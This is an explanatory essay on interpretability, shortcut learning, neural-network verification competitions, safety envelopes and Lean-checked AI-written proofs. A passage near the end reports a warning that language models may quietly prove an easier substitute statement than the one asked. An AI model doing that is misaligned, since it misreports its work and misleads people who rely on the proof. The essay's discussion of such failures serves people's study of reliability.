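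Finding the part of a model responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee a simple repair. Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each language model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The components that promote answering act early, and the later ones that promote "I don't know" are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later components by a factor of 1,000 left the number of unwarranted answers largely unchanged. A small additional model did improve the decisions, but it had to learn from examples how to combine the signals.

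### A high score for the wrong reason

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

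About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. A program that ranked the X-rays by institution alone would have had an AUC of 0.861. Networks could easily pick up this clue, since one that the researchers trained to recognise the source of an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time.

This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a clue that works in its training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Testing on held-out pictures from the same hospitals could not reveal the shortcut, because it worked on them too. When Zech and colleagues selected training data with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the network performed about as well on the Indiana pictures as on the held-out ones.

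A readable model can learn a misleading pattern just as easily. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. The model added up a separate, visible contribution from each fact about the patient, so people could see the one for asthma and remove it. In the 1990s, researchers had trained a neural network on the same data. It was their most accurate model, but they decided not to use it on patients because a rule-learning program had exposed the asthma pattern and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

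### Readable models instead of opaque ones

Caruana's model was also slightly more accurate than an opaque alternative built from many decision trees, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalized from such cases and argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

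Her best-known example concerns predictions of whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin's group had a computer search for a short list of rules instead. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and both are right only about two-thirds of the time. (COMPAS is unreadable mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret, which is a different problem from the opacity of a neural network.)

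Rudin gave a reason to expect this result elsewhere. If a great many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. She also objected to separate explanations of opaque models. An explanation that matched the model on every input could fully replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some inputs.

Later evidence on tables of data, such as medical or credit records, partly supports her. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared readable models like Caruana's with common opaque ones on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But in 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a large network trained on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned combinations of the best earlier methods. Readable models had matched roughly that earlier standard, so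 choosing one may now mean losing some accuracy on small tables too, though how much depends on the dataset.

Rudin's claim was about data whose columns are meaningful by themselves, such as age or number of earlier offences. The 150,528 colour values in a street picture are not meaningful individually, and no short list of rules about them detects pedestrians.

### A network whose method people worked out

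People can sometimes work out what learned weights do. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, and 130 − 113 = 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

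Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from the weights:

1. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle.
2. It combines the angles of the two numbers into the angle of their sum.
3. It compares that angle with the angle of every possible answer *c* and gives the highest score to the one that matches.

It does this on five circles at once, each with a different step size *k*. Its score for an answer *c* is approximately

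$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

where the numbers *α<sub>k</sub>* set the weight of each circle. One circle would not separate the answers well. The correct answer would score 1, but the closest wrong one would score 0.998. With five equally weighted circles, the right answer to 70 + 60 scores 5, while its neighbour 18 scores about −2.

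The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss went down, so the unexplained part was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five step sizes from the scores made the network perform worse, but removing all the others made it perform slightly better.

Anyone can measure the network's accuracy by running all 12,769 pairs through it, without reading how it works. We need to read the network to explain why it is right on pairs that were not in its training data. The original explanation was incomplete because it described one layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turned one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) filled this gap for related networks that add modulo 59. In those networks, each unit in the layer computes the area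 of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the total area. The researchers confirmed this in another 150 networks.

### How far the reading reaches in larger models

Language models are much harder to read, partly because a single unit often takes part in several unrelated computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a readable stand-in for part of a model. The stand-in's units, called features, usually respond to one thing that a person can name, such as a word or a place. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones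 for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make models easier to read in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of the weights to zero during training, so each unit had only a few connections. One of these *sparse* models completes Python code, and must close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. The sparse model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. In this case, reading a model revealed an error that an ordinary test might have missed.

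Other researchers have since measured how much of a model they can explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model describe where each one mattered. They accepted a description only if it also held on new text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for the few units behind individual word predictions in a small model trained on children's stories. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched larger models for the connections that handle animacy, roughly whether a noun refers to a living thing.

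| Work | Model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Small 18-layer language model | Prompts where the stand-in predicts the same next word | 50% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts where tracing gave satisfying insight | About 25% |
| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Two sparse models | Nonzero weights with a reliable description | 15% and 9.6% |
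| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Two ordinary models | Nonzero weights with a reliable description | 1.5% and 0.4% |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Small sparse story model | Predictions that 50 units or fewer reproduce at least 95% | 14 of 15 |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion weights | Performance on one concept that the selected connections preserve | At least 85% |

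The high figures at the bottom are for single behaviours that the researchers chose in advance, and they set the 85% threshold themselves. The figures for whole models are much lower, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. All of these models are small or old compared with the leading models of late 2026.

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows how hard it is to read a network like a program. Rewriting a one-layer model as direct connections between readable parts turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. Many of these connections are meaningless by-products of packing so much into a small model. For example, one strong connection makes "utions" more likely after "IN", although that sequence never occurs in the training text. Removing the least effective 70% of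 the connections barely harmed the model, but the remaining ones still outnumbered the original weights.

Sparse models avoid some of this difficulty, but Gao and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run. The researchers had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

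### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Understanding how a model works can also help prove how accurate it is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy what they attend to. For 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 40s together get 47%, so the networks pick the right answer by a narrow margin.

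There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers compared a proof that tries them all with shorter proofs that use the explanation:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check the network's parts separately | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the checks | 70.2% | About 2 million |

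The middle proof takes about four million times less work than trying every input, but its error bound is nearly 60 times the number of errors the networks make. The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, so a proof has to cover the case where they all push the output towards the wrong answer, like the aligned changes in an adversarial example. In a larger network, these worst-case allowances can add up and make the guarantee useless.

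Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, set a demanding standard for understanding a model: they try to work out its accuracy from the weights alone, at least as efficiently as they could estimate it by running examples. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains tiny networks for simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 weights is wrong about once in 13,000 lists, because certain quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. Knowing this, ARC could write a version with every weight set to 1 or −1 that is always right. ARC also used its analysis of a network with 32 weights to build a version by hand that raised accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%.

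That is the kind of repair a programmer makes, but it soon becomes difficult. ARC has studied a network with 432 weights that is right 95.3% of the time, and has not fully understood it. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 units do and built a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't work out the original's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on sample inputs.

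A computer might be able to use explanations that no person can read. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network, which is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. However, those networks have random weights, and the underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), names trained networks as a key challenge. ARC's longer-term plan, set out in *competing with sampling*, allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. If that worked, people could know how accurate an opaque model is, but they might still not know how to fix it.

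### Programs too long for anyone to read

Some conventional programs are also too large for any one person to read and understand as a whole. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025. Someone who read a line every two seconds for eight hours a day would need about 11 working years to finish, and much of the code would have changed by then.

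Programmers rarely need to read a whole program to find a fault. They can stop the program where it goes wrong and trace the faulty value back through the few functions that handled it. They can also search the program's history. If an old version works but the current one, 1,000 changes later, fails, a programmer can test the version halfway between them, rule out half the changes, and repeat. About ten tests identify the change responsible, which may be only a few lines long. Engineers can search the saved stages of a model's training in the same way, but one training step may adjust millions of weights slightly, so engineers who find the right step still learn little about what to change.

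Large rule-based programs are still harder to repair, as DEC found with XCON, and people can miss errors even in code they can read. In 2012 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, released a version that failed to check the stated length of a message. Attackers could use the fault, later named Heartbleed, to read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but the fault only became public two years later. The developers repaired it with a short length check, and they could say exactly which messages the check would reject.

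## Can proofs and rule-based checkers remove the remaining errors?

The length check that fixed Heartbleed covers every message, including those nobody has ever sent. Engineers can also prove some statements about learned models that cover inputs nobody has tried. Where they can't, they can sometimes have a short rule-based program check each of the model's answers before anyone acts on it.

### A proof for every input in a region

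Many networks alternate weighted sums with units that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a unit computes max(0, *z*) and has the name *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit. A tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how a proof works:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

At the point (1, 0.5), *h*₁ is 1.5, *h*₂ is 0.5 and *y* is 1. Suppose a positive *y* means "pedestrian", and an engineer wants to know whether *y* stays positive when each input moves by up to 0.1 in either direction. The region contains infinitely many points, so testing can't settle the question. *Interval bounds* can, by tracking the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

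1. *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x*₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Their sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and their difference between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. *y* is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

That proves *y* positive for every point in the region. If the inputs may move by 0.3, the same steps give a sum between 0.9 and 2.1 and a difference between −0.1 and 1.1, which the ReLU turns into a range from 0 to 1.1. The bounds on *y* are then −0.2 and 2.1, which don't prove *y* positive, although it never falls below 0.4. The lower bound is too low because the method combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂. These can't occur together, because *h*₁ is lowest only when *x*₁ is 0.7 and *h*₂ is highest only when *x*₁ is 1.3.

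One remedy is to cut the region into smaller pieces and bound each piece separately. Halving both ranges gives four:

| Range of *x*₁ | Range of *x*₂ | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.9 |

All four lower bounds are positive, which completes the proof. A verifier can also split on whether a ReLU is on or off. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second unit is on and *y* simplifies to 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4. If *x*₁ is smaller, the unit is off and *y* is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9.

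### Why the splits multiply

Halving the range of each input gives 4 pieces for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and 2<sup>150,528</sup> for the 150,528 values of a colour picture. The number of on-off cases doubles with every unit that could be either on or off within the region, so 300 such units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. In a small region, most units usually stay on or stay off throughout, as *h*₁ did, and the verifier then has far fewer cases to check.

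Could a cleverer method avoid the growth altogether? Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. A violation of a property is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the network on the offending input. But deciding whether a violation exists is as hard as a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

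$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A single ReLU can therefore compute "*a* or *b* or *c*", and a network with one such unit for each clause can evaluate a long formula. A verifier that quickly found out whether the network's output ever reaches a certain value would also quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of values makes every clause of such a formula true.

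The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. It also does not prove that verification time must grow exponentially. Computer scientists used to assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption in October 2026.

Ordinary code is even harder to verify in one respect, because a program with loops may never stop, and Turing's result rules out any method that answers every question about every such program. A ReLU network always finishes, and splitting eventually settles any question of the kind above. However, programmers can write code in parts that each have a stated purpose and prove each part correct separately, while trained weights are not divided up in this way.

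The best verifiers reduce the number of splits by using tighter bounds. Instead of two numbers for each unit, they keep straight-line formulas in the inputs, which preserve the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same *x*₁. In the example with a movement of 0.3, the number entering the second ReLU runs from −0.1 to 1.1. A straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above it everywhere in between, which gives

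$$h_2 \leq \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad y \geq \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. This bound proves that *y* is positive without any split, and it is close to the true minimum of 0.4.

### Networks that tell aircraft how to turn

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the scores in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for the aircraft's onboard computers. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and together the networks take up roughly a thousandth of the space.

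Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and gives the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write that property as ranges for five named quantities and a condition on the scores, without defining what an aircraft looks like.

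The verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes Katz and colleagues' method as an extension of the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear conditions. The method temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if the repairs don't resolve them.

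Ten such properties, applied across the 45 networks, make 186 cases. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools have now settled all 186, with a limit of just under two minutes per case. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

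A violation is also useful, because it shows engineers the exact situation in which the network breaks the rule. But a network that satisfied all ten properties could still give poor advice in situations the properties don't cover, and nobody has proved that the networks always agree with the table they replaced.

### How far the verifiers reach

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again in the latest round.

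| Regular track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 7 | 13 |
| Cases | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Cases that the winner settled | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Tools with at least one wrong or unsupported result | 3, or 5 with a small allowance for rounding | 8 |

The success rates are high largely because many of the networks were small. In both years, 1,080 of the cases concerned text classifiers with about 4,000 adjustable numbers and 30 inputs. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million adjustable numbers. The winner settled all 18 cases for that network, but some of them involved changing only a single pixel. It settled 64.5% of the cases on CIFAR-100 pictures, after the organisers of that test had removed the easiest ones. It also settled 62.5% of the cases for two small vision transformers, whose design is related to that of language models but which had fewer than 80,000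 adjustable numbers each.

Verifiers are themselves programs with bugs, which can produce wrong results. In one 2025 test, the designers hid counterexamples in 50 cases. The tool NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of these cases as safe, and another, CORA, wrongly reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently.

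In the 2026 competition, the tool Agate had 955 wrong or unsupported results, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Even the winner had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 cases, although two researchers had built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

A tool with a clean record in the competition may still have made false claims of safety. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a case, so they discover a false claim only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each claim to come with a written proof that a separate program could check.

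Networks that are easy to verify are also less accurate at present. The 2026 round included image classifiers that the researchers had trained specifically so that a verifier could prove them stable. The table shows how often three of these models were right, and how often they were both right and provably stable under every change of the stated size:

| Pictures | Change allowed per value | Right | Right and provably stable |
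|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The best undefended model gets 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, and the best defended one withstood a standard set of attacks on 75% of them at 8/255. Some of the difference between 75% and 35.5% may come from attacks nobody has tried yet, but most of it probably reflects the accuracy researchers still give up to make a model provable. Even with these models, the verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the pictures.

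### The property that nobody can state

A proof of stability around a picture shows that no small change to the picture will change the system's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. If a detector misses a man on the kerb and a verifier proves the detector stable for that picture, it will also miss him in every slightly altered version that the proof covers.

The regions are also tiny compared with the changes that occur in real camera use. One VNN-COMP test checks whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

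Faster verifiers would enlarge the regions, but engineers still couldn't prove what they most want to prove, that the detector recognises every pedestrian. The proof would need a specification of a pedestrian, which nobody has. A program that could test whether a picture met that specification would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers wouldn't need to train another one.

Tasks with a few meaningful inputs don't have this problem. Another VNN-COMP test covers controllers for systems whose full state is two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. Entrants must prove or disprove that certain safety conditions hold in every state within set limits, not just around chosen examples. In 2025 the winner settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

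### A reliable checker around an unreliable model

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A model that guesses factors badly is still useful if a short program multiplies them and rejects every wrong guess. If the model is right on 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts are all wrong is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five are wrong, the system returns nothing, which counts as an abstention rather than an error.

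The safety envelope that Salay and colleagues suggest applies this idea to a controller. Suppose a learned model drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is *v*²/2*b* = 400/16 = 25 metres. Ten times a second, the model proposes an action and a rule-based program checks it:

1. The model proposes accelerating by 2 metres per second per second.
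2. In the next tenth of a second the car would travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second, from which it would need another 25.5 metres to stop.
3. If a stationary obstacle is 30 metres away, the program allows the action, because 27.5 metres is less than 30.
4. If the obstacle is 27 metres away, the program refuses and brakes instead. The car stops with 2 metres to spare.

Every action the program allows leaves enough room to brake at the next check, and braking never uses more room than it saves. The car therefore can't hit a stationary obstacle, however bad the model's proposals are. The engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

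The proof assumes that the brakes work as well as stated, which they won't on ice, and that the program has the correct distance to the obstacle. In a car, that distance usually depends on another learned model, which detects pedestrians. If that model misses someone, the envelope won't make the car brake for them. The envelope can therefore make driving decisions safe only relative to what the car has detected. A radar that measures distances directly would help, although it has errors of its own.

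Engineers can also try to prove that the controller and the machine it steers are safe together. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a competition for such proofs that complements VNN-COMP. These proofs are harder than proving a property of a single answer, because each action changes the next input and small uncertainties can grow from step to step. The proof also depends on an accurate mathematical description of the machine.

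### Mathematics that AI writes and Lean checks

This approach has succeeded most clearly in mathematics, where a complete checker already exists. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof written in the program's own formal language. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and conclude that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. Lean accepts that step because it follows from the rules of arithmetic. If the author had written 2(*m* − *n*) by mistake, Lean would reject it. Lean applies the same check whether the author is a professor or a language model.

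Lean's *kernel*, the part that makes the final decision, is a small rule-based program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that people have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The article also describes the largest test so far. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every two seconds would take nearly five working years. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

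Until recently, few people had the time to translate research into Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that each page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and guesses that research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would have needed 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, while OpenAI's system took 17 hours.

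### The three papers that OpenAI withdrew

Not all AI-written mathematics comes with such a check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, so the rest depended on ordinary reading.

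OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), citing a report by Retraction Watch, states that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting claims in some of them.

The withdrawn papers probably had no Lean proofs, although there is no confirmation of this in the published accounts. Lean would have rejected a proof that contained the faulty step. If Lean had accepted a different proof of the same theorem, the theorem would still have been true, and OpenAI could have corrected the text instead of withdrawing it. The company had also warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers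 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The incident is therefore better evidence about the reliability of the model's unchecked output than about the reliability of Lean.

Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that is a minimum, because it counts only serious errors that somebody found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

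### Faults in the checker

The proof checker Lean has bugs, like any other program. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean accepted because of a bug. The theorem is true, but its real proof is much longer. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that Lean's developers merged a fix for the main bug about three hours after learning of it and fixed a remaining mismatch within five days.

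The fake proof used an option called native_decide, which settles a step by running compiled code. Accepting such a proof means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and here the list included an extra one for the compiler, so a careful reader had a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a simpler shortcut, the word "sorry", which an author can put in place of a missing proof. Lean then accepts everything built on the gap. In the ten results that the article examines, the main files used neither native_decide nor "sorry".

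Like the errors in CompCert and seL4, these faults occurred in or depended on parts outside the proof. But they are easier to guard against than errors in a learned model, because people can automatically search for the two shortcuts and check the same proof with a different kernel.

### AI-written code with proofs

Lean can also check proofs about programs. In *Lean*, a talk given in March 2026, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean the month before. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

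This lets users of AI-written code avoid choosing between reading all of it and trusting a test score. An unreliable learned model may have written the code, but the code itself is a rule-based program, and the proof holds no matter who wrote the code. A learned model can therefore help produce software that is right every time for tasks that have a specification, as long as the compiler and the hardware work as assumed.

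### When the checked statement is the wrong one

Suppose a customer asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a natural requirement for a compression program is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets that requirement without compressing anything.

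Language models can fall into these traps or take advantage of them. Jones (2026) warns safety engineers in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a model may rewrite a question into an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. The risk is greatest where the same system writes both the statement and the proof. For example, AxiomProver, a tool from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from English into Lean and then develops a proof (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but it can't check whether the translation matches what the person meant.

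Small differences in notation can also change a statement. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. This makes it false that (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a*, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. Lean would reject a proof of that statement, but it can accept a proof of a statement that is true only because of this unusual subtraction, even though the version the writer intended is false.

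At least people have much less to read. To accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician only has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines. The conjecture is that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a certain line, and mathematicians agree on what that means.

The statement was much harder to judge in another case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The question is part of a million-dollar prize problem. Five outside physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and accepted it on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They didn't claim to understand the full written proof of 1,147 pages.

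Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly rules out the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless further results accompany it. His objection is to what was proved, not to the logic, so experts can disagree about whether the Lean code answers the question even if the code is entirely correct.

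The written explanation may also differ from the checked proof. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem stands, but mathematicians who learn the method from the paper are relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

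Shared definitions reduce the risk, since authors who use them don't have to write their own. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. A mistake in one of those definitions would affect every result that uses it, but many more people would have a chance to notice the mistake.

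*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that deciding what people want may remain a human job even after machines can write and check all the proofs. But engineers can test a specification before relying on it by trying it on programs they know are wrong. A specification for sorting should reject a program that always returns an empty list, and one for leap years should reject a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. If either specification accepts the wrong program, engineers have to correct that specification before a proof is useful.
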